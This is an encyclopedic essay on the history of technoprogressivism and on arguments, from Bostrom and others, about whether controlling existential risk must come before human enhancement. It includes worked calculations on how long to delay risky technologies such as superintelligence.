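# Technoprogressivism and the control of technological risk as a condition for human enhancement

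## What technoprogressivism is and where it came from

Technoprogressivism is the view that technological progress frees people only when democratic institutions regulate it and when its costs, risks and benefits are shared fairly among everyone concerned. Its supporters expect technology to cure many diseases, greatly lengthen lives, release people from work they do only to survive, and eventually increase intelligence. They expect harm on a similar scale if companies, armies or rich individuals alone decide how to use it. The word came into use in the mid-2000s, and a small circle of mostly American and European writers largely defined it. Many of them are transhumanists, and some also conclude that societies have to find and manage the dangers of powerful technologies before they can have the larger benefits. That conclusion was not part of the original definition, and the history of the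 word shows roughly where it was added.

Enhancement is the use of technology to raise human capacities above their normal range, or to add new ones, rather than to cure illness. For example, a drug that restores a patient's failing memory counts as an enhancement when a healthy student takes it to learn faster. Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome basic biological limits such as ageing and limited intelligence. The sociologist James Hughes (2012), in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, traces the name to the biologist Julian Huxley, who wanted a word for "man remaining man, but transcending himself".

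Bioconservatism is religious or secular opposition to technologies that would alter human nature or basic human limits. Hughes's secular examples include two liberal bioethicists, George Annas and Lori Andrews, who argued in 2002 that the law should treat human enhancement as a "crime against humanity", because enhanced people might one day enslave or kill the rest. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published an early catalogue of such risks in 2001, ranging from asteroid impacts to totalitarian mind control. He also counted global security among the conditions for the transhumanist project.

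### Carrico's essays

In 2004 Dale Carrico was a doctoral student in rhetoric at the University of California, Berkeley, and a fellow of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a new think tank that Hughes and Bostrom had founded. People who looked him up online kept asking whether he was a transhumanist, and that December he explained in a two-part essay that he was not. In the first part, published on IEET's website, he complained that he could not tell what the label would commit him to. Some definitions were so broad that they seemed to include anyone with glasses or a pacemaker, while others were so narrow that they excluded people who already used the name. The label was also associated with the market libertarianism and hyper-individualism of the dot-com years, and Carrico thought transhumanists had largely earned that association. He also distrusted the idea of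 a technological identity. He wrote that joining a campaign for a particular outcome feels different from joining a church, and that people who spend their time policing the boundaries of a church lose allies they need for the campaign.

As a replacement, the second part of *The Trouble with "Transhumanism"* (Carrico, 2004) proposed two "sensibilities", bioconservative and "tech-progressive", with provisional definitions. A tech-progressive supports technological development in general and the genetic, prosthetic and cognitive modification of human beings in particular, and believes that technology can empower and emancipate people when legitimate, democratic and accountable authorities regulate it so that its actual stakeholders share its costs, risks and benefits fairly. Carrico thought that the same person might take the bioconservative side on one question and the tech-progressive side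 on the next, and that reasonable people on both sides would oppose unsafe, unfair or undemocratic development.

Over the next two years Carrico built this into a longer essay, *Technocentrism, Technophilia, and Technophobia*, which he revised many times. It starts from the lack of a familiar English word for someone who pays close attention to both the promise and the danger of technology. A "technophile" is uncritically enthusiastic about technology, and a "technophobe" uncritically dreads it. Carrico wrote that people mistook him for a technophile because he thought technology might end poverty and needless suffering, and for a technophobe because he thought it was nearly always dangerous when national, corporate or cultural interests drove it without democratic control.

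A later version of the essay adds a third group, technophiles who believe in unregulated markets. Carrico called them "retro-futurists" and argued that they have more in common with bioconservatives than either side would like to admit. Bioconservatives treat the existing human body as natural and therefore off limits, retro-futurists treat the existing market order the same way, and both appeals to nature remove a question from democratic argument.

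*Technoprogressivism Beyond Technophilia and Technophobia* (2006), the August 2006 revision, contains the statement that later writers adopted. It says that technological progress without progress toward a more just distribution of its costs, risks and benefits "will not be regarded as true 'progress' at all". It also says that better democracy, greater fairness, less violence and a wider culture of rights are "desirable but inadequate in themselves" to deal with the problems of a technological society, unless advances in science and technology support them and put them into practice. Progress therefore requires both social and technological advances. The first claim is aimed at libertarians who measure progress by inventions alone, and the second at reformers who think politics can do without them.

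The definition came with a programme. Carrico wanted a guaranteed basic income, so that automation would not just concentrate wealth. He also wanted universal health care and a lifelong grant that people could choose to spend on modifying themselves. Because many of the problems were global, he wanted a democratic world federation. The first two proposals reflected a fear that the rich would get enhancement and long life well before anyone else, turning social injustice into something like a division between species.

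The definition sets no order in time, which matters for what later writers made of it. In a 2007 essay for IEET, Carrico gave political progress a "structural" priority over technical progress, arguing that science depends on stable, informed and accountable societies, and that corporate and military competition already steers much of research. He still thought technoprogressives would usually be most useful working on concrete technical questions, because plenty of established organisations already worked for democracy and rights. His argument does not rank safety above enhancement.

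Sharing a risk fairly is also different from reducing it. Human extinction would affect everyone alike, so a rule about distribution gives little reason to oppose a technology that threatened it. The objection would have to rest on the clause about accountable authorities, who can refuse a risk on behalf of people who never agreed to take it.

### Hughes and the IEET

Hughes had been working toward a similar position within the transhumanist movement. In the 1990s the movement's best-known organisation was the philosopher Max More's Extropy Institute. It leaned toward anarcho-capitalism, the doctrine that markets can replace the state, and its members blamed government regulation for slow medical progress. Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce then founded the World Transhumanist Association, which was more academic and more politically mixed. The essay *The Politics of Transhumanism*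 described the left-wing futurist projects of the period as a "proto-'democratic transhumanism'". In his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), Hughes argued for a fully developed version, a social-democratic transhumanism that he presented as the natural product of the Enlightenment's egalitarian wing.

The two vocabularies merged quickly. Hughes interviewed Carrico in January 2005 for a broadcast that IEET published as *Technoprogressives (parts 1 & 2)* (2005). Two months later *The Third Axis* (Hyink, 2005), another essay on the institute's site, opened with Carrico's definition and then described a scenario in which automation takes over all paid work. By 2012 Hughes could report that left-wing transhumanists had dropped "democratic transhumanism" for "the more mellifluous 'technoprogressive'", although Carrico had proposed the word to avoid calling himself a transhumanist.

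It is hard to say how many technoprogressives there were. In three surveys of the World Transhumanist Association between 2003 and 2007, Hughes found that left-wing members outnumbered conservatives and libertarians by two to one, but only 16 per cent of respondents in 2007 chose the label "technoprogressive". According to Hughes, who was a participant in these events, libertarians and believers in a coming machine superintelligence campaigned in 2009, with financial backing from the investor Peter Thiel, to take control of the association's board from the left, and largely succeeded.

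In the same year the institute adopted a definition from Wikipedia. Treder (2009), in *What is a Technoprogressive?*, quoted the entry and wrote that the IEET was "mostly satisfied" with it. The entry closely follows Carrico's text and keeps both sides of it. The institute later used different wording. According to IEET's *Technoprogressive Ideology*, innovations empower people when they are made safe and effective through democratic and transparent regulation, "and then made universally and equitably available". The same sentence appears in the abstract of a talk by Hughes, IEET's *What is Technoprogressive Thought?* (2014).

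The change is small but relevant to risk. Carrico's formula was about who carries the risks, while the newer one requires safety and puts it before access. This is only the order that drug regulators already follow, with trials before sales. The further claim that humanity must control its most dangerous technologies before it pursues the aims of transhumanism needs a much longer argument, about risks that no single product trial could reveal.

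### Treder's grid

Mike Treder, who wrote for the IEET, also tried to show where technoprogressives stand in relation to everyone else. In *Technoprogressives and Transhumanists*, Treder (2009) asked readers two questions. The first was how quickly people should develop and implement transformative new technologies: not at all, slowly, "cautiously, but aggressively", or full speed ahead. The second was how many people should be able to benefit: all, most, some (those who can afford a reasonable cost), few (only the elite), or none. The answers form a grid, with speed along one side and access along the other.

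| Position | How fast | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-line bioconservative | Not at all | No one |
| Technoprogressive | Usually cautiously but aggressively; for some, slowly | Everyone, or as many as feasible |
| Libertarian transhumanist, in the form Treder found hardest to understand | Full speed ahead | Those who can pay, however high the price |
| Treder's own position | As fast as is safe and responsible | Everyone who wants it |

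Treder thought that nearly all transhumanists would choose one of the two faster speeds, but that their answers on access would range from "all" to "few". Access therefore separates libertarians from technoprogressives more than speed does. Someone who answered "slowly" on speed could be either a bioconservative or a technoprogressive, depending on their answer about access.

The grid is useful for sorting people quickly, but neither of its questions is about who decides, which Carrico considered essential. A careful company that developed life extension on its own authority and gave it to everyone would count as technoprogressive on the grid, even though no democratic body had a say.

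Treder's own position does not quite fit the grid either. He wanted new technologies "as fast as it can be done safely and responsibly". This comes closer than any other early formulation to making the control of risk a condition of enhancement. The speed it permits depends on how dangerous a technology turns out to be. A low-risk drug might be developed at full speed, while work on a self-spreading organism might have to go very slowly or stop. Treder evidently expected development to be fairly fast in most cases, since he counted himself both a transhumanist and a technoprogressive and placed himself at a radical end of each group. Someone who thought the hazards were greater could accept the same rule and side with the bioconservatives on nearly every particular technology.

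### What readers of the institute believed in 2013

The most detailed evidence about who used the word comes from a 2013 IEET survey. More than 400 readers of the IEET's website answered, and the IEET reported that 48 per cent of them identified as technoprogressive. Respondents chose to take part, so the results describe an interested audience, not the public or even transhumanists at large.

One aim was to find out how far technoprogressivism overlaps with transhumanism and singularitarianism. The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and starts to improve itself rapidly, after which humans no longer direct history. Singularitarians expect it, and some centre their plans on it. In *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, Hughes (2013) reported that almost half of the whole sample supported both transhumanism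 and singularitarianism to some extent, roughly a quarter supported only transhumanism, and roughly a third supported neither, so almost nobody believed in the singularity but rejected transhumanism.

Among the technoprogressives in this audience, IEET found that 65 per cent strongly supported transhumanism and 63 per cent supported singularitarianism. Hughes reported that 40 per cent were indifferent or opposed to singularitarianism. The last two figures add up to slightly more than 100 per cent, but either way a majority supported singularitarianism and a large minority did not.

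It is not clear what supporters and non-supporters of singularitarianism disagreed about. Only 52 per cent of supporters agreed that emerging technologies would cause an abrupt and cataclysmic worldwide change by 2050, as did 31 per cent of non-supporters. The idea attracted 58 per cent of the radical left and 45 per cent of other respondents. Hughes suggested that revolutionaries have long been drawn to the notion of a sudden break leading to a new social order.

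The technoprogressives leaned left politically, but not all of them were on the left. They could choose more than one political label, and IEET found that 69 per cent chose a liberal or social-democratic one, 34 per cent a radical-left one and 14 per cent a libertarian-right one. The last figure surprised the institute because the word "technoprogressive" had begun as a criticism of libertarian transhumanism. About 91 per cent were white and 91 per cent were male, and half held a master's, doctoral or professional degree. This is an awkwardly narrow group for a doctrine about sharing technology fairly among all who have a stake in it, and the institute acknowledged that it had a lot of work to do to broaden its appeal.

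Hughes used the results to explain how technoprogressives differ from singularitarians. Technoprogressives accept that rapid advances in artificial intelligence and related fields are plausible, but they insist that collective action and public policy are essential to making the outcome safe and its benefits equitable. They also tend to doubt the "hard take-off", in which a machine passes from roughly human ability to vast superiority almost at once, and to expect social impacts to build up slowly enough for democracies to deal with them. Their confidence that democratic institutions can manage the danger rests partly on that forecast, because much of the legislation and public debate would come too late if the change were sudden.

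Every constituency in the survey wanted the institute to give global catastrophic risks a higher priority. A follow-up four years later suggests that concern about these risks was not what distinguished technoprogressives. In *What Do Technoprogressives Believe in 2017?*, Hughes (2017) found that 54 per cent of respondents now used the label, and identified the fourteen statements that technoprogressives were most likely to agree with. Ninety per cent of technoprogressives agreed with at least ten. The statements cover health insurance, wealth concentration, the right to enhance oneself, automation, genetically modified crops and abortion. They do not include the view that societies should control dangers before going ahead with enhancement. The closest statements lean towards the opposite view: that it is better to embrace technology than to ban it, and that inheritable genetic engineering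 will not always be dangerous.

### The Technoprogressive Declaration

In November 2014, a "technoprogressive caucus" at the TransVision conference in Paris drafted the Technoprogressive Declaration, a common statement for the movement. The drafters were members of the French Transhumanist Association (Technoprog), Amon Twyman for Zero State and the Institute for Social Futurism, David Wood of London Futurists, and Hughes for the IEET. IEET's *What is Technoprogressivism?* (2015) contains the declaration's text and list of signatories.

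The Declaration opens by calling the world "unacceptably unequal and dangerous" and saying that emerging technologies could make it dramatically better or worse. Its core commitment, which restates Carrico's two sides, is that "both technological progress and democracy are required" for humanity's continuing emancipation from its constraints. It then lists allies, including defenders of workers and the unemployed and the movements for reproductive rights, drug law reform, disability rights, sexual and gender minorities and digital rights. It calls for much more public research on ageing, universal access to any resulting therapies, and a guaranteed income, health care and lifelong education for everyone.

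The drafters denied any distinction between therapies and enhancement, which would make the usual definition of enhancement meaningless. The denial has a practical purpose, because without the distinction, a public health system that pays for therapy would have no principled reason to refuse to pay for longer life or better memory. But critics of enhancement rely on the distinction, and most of the argument makes little sense without it.

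The other passage asks technoprogressives to join movements working to reduce existential risks, to alert those movements to emerging threats they do not yet take seriously, and to propose ways new technologies could lower the risks. It expresses confidence that international cooperation can meet both natural and man-made threats. The Declaration gives existential risk its own paragraph, near the end and among several other causes, but does not make reducing it a condition of anything else. Elsewhere the Declaration calls for reforms to speed up the approval of drugs and devices, and also insists that technologies be well regulated. These demands are compatible if the present rules are slow for bad reasons, but the Declaration does not explain how to identify such rules.

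Seven organisations and 56 individuals had signed by January 2015, though the IEET described the list as still "in formation". The organisations were the French and German transhumanist associations, Zero State, the Terasem Movement, Spain's Alianza Futurista, the IEET and a transhumanist media centre. The individuals included Natasha Vita-More, who chaired Humanity+ (the renamed World Transhumanist Association), the Terasem founder Martine Rothblatt, the sociologist Steve Fuller, the philosophers Susan Schneider and Russell Blackford, and the chairs of the Italian and German transhumanist associations. None of the hoped-for allies among trade unions, disability groups and civil liberties organisations had signed. Carrico had not signed either, though the suggested readings under the text include an essay he wrote in 2005.

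### Carrico's objection

By then Carrico had given the word up. In *Do We Need "Technoprogressive" Politics?* (2012), a short post on his blog, he wrote that he stopped using it when he saw transhumanists and "other Robot Cult types" use it to make their message respectable. His main objection, though, was that there is no separate politics of technology for the word to name. He argued that commitments to democracy, equality and sustainability come first, and that views about particular technologies follow from them once a person knows enough science. Someone on the democratic left who understands gene editing or automation therefore already has everything that "technoprogressive" was meant to add. In his view, the label only invites people to identify with technology in the abstract, an identity open to anyone, and he blamed himself for having created it.

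Three years earlier, Carrico (2009) had made the same point directly against Hughes in *james hughes flogs for robot cult*. He argued that the liberals, greens, anarchists and anarcho-capitalists in the "big tent" Hughes celebrated could not share a view of technology, because people with such different politics disagree about which devices to build, who should own them and what they are for, and little remains once those questions are set aside. He also accused Hughes of wrongly crediting transhumanism with support for a basic income, when only a "vanishingly small minority" of transhumanists favoured one.

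The best reply comes from Hughes, although he did not write it as an answer to Carrico. In *Technoprogressivism Under Trump*, Hughes (2016) described technoprogressivism as an "ideological tendency" that has appeared in progressive politics for two hundred years, in feminism, environmentalism, disability rights and left-wing economics, usually among people who did not know they had anything in common. The IEET arose partly to represent this tendency against the libertarianism of Silicon Valley billionaires. The tendency also differed from a left that Hughes considered too hostile to new technology to offer an attractive future. If both descriptions are fair, a third word is useful, because "transhumanist" does not distinguish technoprogressives from the libertarians and "progressive" does not distinguish them from that left. Hughes compared the tendency to feminism, and the comparison can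 go further than he took it. In principle, a general belief in equality covers everything feminists want, yet few people think this makes the name "feminism" redundant.

Carrico's own 2004 definition also provides a reply, because it already included active support for genetic, prosthetic and cognitive modification and appeared on the website of an institute that two transhumanists had founded. The transhumanists who adopted the definition did not have to change it much.

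Hughes seems to have the stronger argument about whether a word was needed, but Carrico more accurately predicted whom it would attract. The 2013 survey found mostly enthusiasts for transhumanism, including some libertarians, and the organisations behind the Declaration were overwhelmingly transhumanist or futurist. The two-to-one majority that Hughes found in the surveys counts somewhat against Carrico's picture of a movement with hardly any left wing, though the surveys do not report how many of that majority wanted a basic income.

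Carrico's objection also applies to the claim that risk control must come first. That claim presupposes the aims of transhumanism and concerns what must happen before anyone can reach them, but Carrico never accepted those aims as a package. He also distrusted politics centred on danger. His 2007 essay for IEET warned that constant talk of risk, security and threat passes for seriousness but in practice strengthens authoritarian and militarist responses to change. He still thought the dangers were real. His post *Thinking Out Loud About Democratic World Federalism* (September 2006) called free-trade globalisation itself an existential risk, because institutions that attend only to near-term profit underestimate wider costs and make both environmental collapse and the use of weapons of mass destruction more likely. Carrico saw democratising those institutions as the way to control the risk,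 so on his view a programme that first handed the job to experts or security agencies and left democracy for later would have the order wrong.

### The movement in 2026

The word now has a looser use as well. In the encyclopedia entry *Techno-progressivism*, Greene (2025) dates the idea to the 1990s and applies it to projects such as Barcelona's open-access model of city government, which have little to do with enhancement. The organised movement still centres on the people who drafted the Declaration. On 19 and 20 September 2026, London Futurists and the IEET held a free conference in London, organised by David Wood. On the event page, *The Technoprogressive Opportunity*, London Futurists asked how a technoprogressive coalition could grow strong enough to counter worldviews "more likely to leave humanity diminished, fragmented, or even extinct". Hughes gave an address, published as *Technoprogressivism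 as 21st-Century Social Democracy* (Hughes, 2026), in which he presented the position as the successor to a social democracy stuck in the last century and included public control of advanced AI among its demands.

Hughes (2026) reports in *IEET News* that about 140 people attended the conference, with opinions on everything "from the Singularity to the minimum wage". The organisers are considering a second conference in Scotland in 2027. The IEET has also outlined a handbook on fifty policy topics, from clinical trials to basic income, and in October 2026 it was still looking for people to write the chapters.

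## Why safety is said to come before enhancement

The argument for putting safety first comes from a transhumanist and is slightly older than the word "technoprogressive". In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) named three "basic conditions" for achieving the aims of transhumanism: global security, technological progress and wide access. He called security the "most fundamental and nonnegotiable" requirement. Nobody can enjoy a longer life after human extinction, but it is much less clear what this implies for a government deciding whether to delay a gene therapy or a powerful machine, and for how long.

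### The steps of the argument

Bostrom did not number his steps, but there are five:

1. What matters most to transhumanists is that people should have the chance to explore "posthuman" ways of living, with far greater capacities for health, thought and feeling than anyone has now.
2. An existential catastrophe would remove that chance for good, because it would either kill everyone or permanently destroy humanity's potential to develop.
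3. Humanity can recover from other failures. Bostrom expected disasters and setbacks with or without enhancement, and picked out this one kind as something to avoid "at any cost".
4. The combined probability of existential catastrophes is substantial.
5. Security is therefore the most fundamental condition for enhancement.

Only the first step of the argument is specific to transhumanism. Bostrom supported it with an analogy. Chimpanzees cannot understand what it is like to be human, and humans may be just as unable to imagine the best posthuman lives. He also used the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you if you would want to want it when perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. On this theory, posthuman life might already be a value for people who do not want it. Bioconservatives reject the first step, but they also need humanity to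 survive, so the rest of the argument gives them much the same reason to prevent extinction.

The second step follows almost directly from the definition of an existential risk. The third matters more, because technological progress is as necessary as security. People cannot overcome ageing and poor memory without advanced tools. Security can rank higher only because extinction is permanent, while a society that progresses too slowly can speed up later. But permanently abandoning advanced technology would also be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, because it would drastically curtail humanity's potential. In this argument, security and progress can therefore conflict over when to develop advanced technology, but not over whether to develop it.

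Bostrom supported the fourth step by citing the philosopher John Leslie, the astronomer Martin Rees and his own earlier work. This is probably the easiest step to doubt, because there are no past human extinctions against which to check estimates of existential risk. If that risk were negligible, security would still be a condition of enhancement, but humanity would meet that condition without any effort.

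Bostrom wrote that, other things being equal, wide access is an argument for moving forward "as quickly as possible". About 150,000 people were dying every day without access to enhancement, and he did not want it to arrive only for some later population. Human beings, he argued, "are not disposable". For the same reason, he rejected a hypothetical exchange in which everyone alive is painlessly killed and replaced with six billion similar people. Two of his three conditions therefore favour speed, though the one he ranked highest may favour delay.

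### What Hughes and Treder add

Technoprogressives share most of this. According to *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005), Hughes held that the best posthuman future requires safe technologies, access for everyone and respect for people's control over their own bodies. *Transhumanist Values* also includes all three. Bostrom thought Hughes differed from the free-market extropians in giving government a much bigger role, both in regulating for safety and in spreading the benefits.

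This also separates Hughes from Bostrom, though less sharply. Bostrom wanted to extend democracy and the rule of law internationally and to act collectively against weapons of mass destruction, including through better surveillance to detect illicit weapons programmes. But he trusted individuals to make their own choices about enhancement. He cited eugenics and Soviet totalitarianism as reasons to be wary of collective decisions about modifying people, and would restrict a person's choice only where it substantially affected others. Hughes would have a public regulator check an enhancement before anyone could sell it.

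Treder contributed the rule that development should go as fast as is safe and responsible. The 2014 Technoprogressive Declaration, which IEET published, added a political condition by calling for regulation and universal access "in strong and just societies". These additions concern who should secure survival and how fast everyone else may proceed in the meantime. They do not make it any more certain that enhancement depends on survival.

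### The Transhumanist Declaration in 1998 and 2009

Transhumanists writing together have been less definite than Bostrom. The passages on risk in *The Transhumanist Declaration*, by Baily, Sandberg and colleagues (1998), changed a good deal over several versions. On 27 March 1998 Bostrom (1998), in *Transhumanist Principles 2.1*, circulated a draft to a mailing list for comment. By 8 April he had announced that the text, now called *Transhumanist Declaration* (1998), was online in a version that would "have to do for now".

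The draft describes two tragedies. In one, the "enormous" benefits of technology fail to arrive because of "ill-motivated technophobia and unnecessary prohibitions". In the other, intelligent life goes extinct in a disaster or war involving advanced technologies. The draft does not rank them, although it says in a separate clause that people have a better chance of turning new technology to their advantage if they are open to it than if they ban it. The version that Bostrom reprinted in his 2005 history keeps both tragedies but drops the words "enormous" and "ill-motivated".

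Bostrom's own emphasis was already changing. *What is Transhumanism?* (Bostrom, 1998) listed extinction among the prospects ahead and warned that adequate defence against hostile nanotechnology (the engineering of matter atom by atom) might prove impossible. In a postscript of September 2001, he called planning to minimise the destructive uses of technology "a central concern".

The board of Humanity+ adopted the present text in March 2009. Four of its eight clauses deal with risk. It no longer mentions technophobia, and the clause that preferred openness to prohibition is gone. The new text calls for research into realistic scenarios that could lead to the loss of most or all of what people value. It describes reducing existential risks as an urgent priority that deserves heavy funding, but the same sentence gives equal standing to preserving life and health, relieving grave suffering and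 improving human foresight and wisdom. Another clause calls for working out how to "reduce risks and expedite beneficial applications", as two parts of one task. Transhumanists were evidently paying more attention to danger in 2009 than in 1998, but they had not agreed that reducing it came first.

### Four meanings of "precondition"

Someone who calls safety a precondition of enhancement could mean any of four things.

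One reading is that enhancement cannot succeed without safety. This is the claim Bostrom actually argued for in 2003. It gives a reason to care about safety but does not establish when to work on it. Strictly speaking, it does not require anyone to work on safety, since a reckless civilisation might survive by luck. Relying on luck is a bad plan because of the high probability of catastrophe in the fourth step.

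No writer discussed here holds that safety comes first in the sense that people must finish the safety work before they begin enhancement in general. The IEET's formula, safety "and then" access, applies the order to one product at a time. Bostrom came close to this view for one class of technology in his 2005 history. Replying to Annas and Andrews, he denied that gene therapy for health or memory was a crime against humanity. But he allowed that the term could fairly describe building something capable of destroying the human race, such as a superintelligent machine, without a thorough risk analysis and adequate safety features.

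A third possibility is that safety outranks every other aim, so that no benefit could justify an increase in existential risk. The phrases "at any cost" and "nonnegotiable" suggest this. Bostrom (2003) explicitly defended this view in *Astronomical Waste*, but only for utilitarians who count all possible future lives. He argued that they should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". Elsewhere in *Transhumanist Values*, he asked only that exploration not impose "unacceptable" existential risks, which implies that some level of risk is acceptable.

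Finally, the claim may mean that safety work must keep pace with development. Treder's rule fits this reading best, and the 2009 Declaration fits it loosely.

| Meaning | What would violate it | Who comes closest |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancement cannot succeed without safety | An existential catastrophe | Bostrom in *Transhumanist Values* |
| Safety work must be finished first | Releasing a technology before completing work on its dangers | The IEET, for each product; Bostrom in 2005, for machines that could kill everyone |
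| Safety outranks every other aim | Accepting more existential risk in exchange for any other good | Bostrom in *Astronomical Waste*, for utilitarians who count future lives |
| Safety work must keep pace | Powerful technology arriving before its safeguards | Treder; Baily and colleagues in the 2009 text |

The five steps establish only that enhancement depends on survival. With the plausible added premise that development creates dangers which safety work can reduce, they also support keeping safety work in pace with development. Ranking safety absolutely above enhancement requires a further premise about how much future people count, and finishing safety work before pursuing enhancement requires the premise that it can be finished. The difference between ranking safety first and keeping pace matters once safety work takes time, because people die while they wait for enhancement.

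### What a year of delay costs

About 150,000 people die each day, or about 55 million a year. Suppose that enhancement would have saved all of them, and that delaying it by a year makes it less likely that the technology kills everyone. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, the delay saves more lives on average than it loses if it lowers that chance by more than about 0.7 percentage points (55 million divided by 8 billion).

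This simple sum depends on several assumptions:

- Enhancement would prevent every death, from accidents and violence as well as from ageing. If it prevented half, the threshold would be about 0.35 points.
- It would reach everyone at once. Slow or unequal access means that fewer people die because of the delay, and so lowers the threshold.
- A year spent on safety puts off the benefits by a full year. Safety work that runs alongside development may cost less time.
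- The technology would otherwise have worked. If it had a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, those who died during the delay lost only an 80 per cent chance of rescue, and the threshold falls to about 0.55 points.
- The catastrophe kills everyone now alive, and no other danger grows or shrinks in the meantime.
- Each death counts the same at any age, and people not yet born do not count.

Because the threshold is in percentage points, whether a delay is justified depends on how dangerous the technology is to begin with. If it has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, a year's work has to remove about a fourteenth of the risk. At 1 per cent, it has to remove more than two-thirds. Below 0.7 per cent, no one-year delay can be justified on this count, however good the work. A cautious person who accepted this calculation would therefore delay very few ordinary enhancements because of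 extinction risk. Most drugs and implants could not kill everyone, and the case for testing them rests on the risk to the patients who use them.

### Counting life-years

Most people who die in a given year are old, so it may seem wrong to count each death equally. If enhancement is modest and gives everyone it saves ten more years, a year's delay means losing 550 million years of life. Extinction would take about 40 years from the average living person, or 320 billion in all, so the threshold falls to roughly 0.17 percentage points. The threshold rises again with more powerful enhancement. It returns to about 0.7 points if rejuvenation gives everyone many centuries, because an 85-year-old who dies a month before it arrives then loses as much as a child would.

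*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) presents a series of models that assume powerful rejuvenation. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts in almost every field. It might invent the medicine that defeats ageing, but it might also kill everyone. Bostrom considered only the interests of people who already exist, of whom 170,000 die every day by his updated figure. He rejected the common comparison with Russian roulette and instead compared developing superintelligence to a dangerous operation for serious heart disease that will otherwise be fatal.

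In the simplest model, the choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy if the chance of survival is more than 40 in 1,400, so the risk of annihilation must be below 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent. These limits are not recommendations, because, as Bostrom pointed out, few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once.

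Bostrom then considered the case in which waiting reduces the risk. The best moment to launch depends on the yearly death rate before launch (m₀), the yearly death rate afterwards (m₁), and the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk (r). Waiting is worthwhile until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r). If the risk starts at 20 per cent and shrinks by a tenth each year, the formula gives a wait of about eight months and a launch at a risk of nearly 19 per cent.

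That short wait depends heavily on one simplification. Bostrom turned 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year. With 8 billion people, this means 200 million deaths a year, while his own figure of 170,000 a day gives 62 million. Most people die late in life, so the death rate over the next few years is lower than the lifetime average. At the current rate of about 0.8 per cent, the same formula gives a wait of about eleven years and a launch at a risk of 6 per cent. The true wait is somewhat shorter, since death rates among people now alive will rise as they age. The simplification does not affect the 97 per cent figure, but it makes delays of a few years look several times more deadly than they are.

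Other adjustments can move the launch date earlier or later. Caring less about the distant future generally favours waiting, because centuries of extra life then count for much less, although a large enough improvement in the quality of life reverses this. Aversion to risk also favours waiting. Giving extra weight to the worst off favours speed, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. This is awkward for technoprogressives, who care about the same groups but also want everyone to have a say in the risks they bear. A poor 80-year-old and a healthy 20-year-old could reasonably want very different launch dates, and a rule about fair sharing does not settle whose date to choose.

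In the more detailed models, safety improves fastest just after a dangerous system first exists, when researchers can study the system and use it in their work. Bostrom supposed several weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, some years of moderate progress, and very little after that. The best plan under these assumptions is often to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he summed up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If he is right about when progress is fastest, much of the safety work would require the technology itself, so nobody could finish that work before building it.

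Bostrom wrote that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, still read it as a case for AI accelerationism, a position he called abhorrent in present circumstances. His reading is partly fair, because when Bostrom let the decision-maker choose both the speed of development and the length of the pause, going faster than the default came out best in many scenarios. But in an exchange about the paper on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom said he would not argue that considering only existing people was the correct stance, or the one he would endorse all things considered. In a preface to the online version, he explained that he had also planned to analyse which timing would minimise existential risk, but had left this for future work that "might never get done".

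### Counting future generations

Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* begins with what looks like an overwhelming case for haste. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ stars, and that each could support about 10¹⁰ people. On these figures, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for every second that humanity delays settling them. If minds could run on computers, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

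He drew the opposite conclusion, because galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of ten million years would lose about 1 per cent of a billion-year future, whereas extinction would lose all of it. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years. At the same rate, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of extinction by about one in a billion. This threshold is nearly seven million times lower than the one that applies when only people now alive are counted.

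This argument works for anyone who adds up welfare across people without discounting it over time, even if they think welfare includes more than pleasure. Bostrom said in the same paper that it does not work for someone who thinks morality concerns only people who exist or will exist anyway. Such a person has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age before the benefits arrive, and so has a strong reason to want speed. Bostrom made the same point in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as the online reading guide *Superintelligence 27* records, so the 2026 paper develops one side of a view he has long held.

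The two papers of 2003 are hard to reconcile on this point. The thought experiment about replacing six billion people depends on existing people having claims that new people cannot cancel. If that is right, the interests of possible future people cannot outweigh those of people now alive merely because there could be far more of them. A transhumanist who accepts the argument for wide access therefore has a reason to doubt the argument for ranking safety absolutely above enhancement.

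The figure of one in a billion also assumes that waiting is safe. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk of launching advanced AI against the other existential risks that accumulate during a delay. If those other risks come to 0.1 per cent a year and advanced AI would remove them, a year's delay has to cut the launch risk by about 0.1 percentage points to break even. That is only a seventh of the threshold for the living, but a million times larger than one in a billion.

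| Who and what counts | Further assumption | Cut in the risk that justifies one year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Lives of people now alive | 55 million preventable deaths a year | 0.7 percentage points |
| Life-years of people now alive | Ten extra years for each person saved | 0.17 points |
| Life-years of people now alive | Rejuvenation for everyone, actual death rate | About 0.7 points |
| Life-years of people now alive | Rejuvenation for everyone, death rate of 2.5 per cent a year | Up to 2.4 points |
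| All future lives | Waiting is safe | One in a billion |
| All future lives | Other dangers of 0.1 per cent a year | 0.1 points |

Whether to wait therefore depends at least as much on ethics as on engineering. Two people could agree on every fact about a technology and still disagree about whether to delay it for decades, because only one of them gives moral weight to people who do not exist yet.

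### Nothing is ever proved safe

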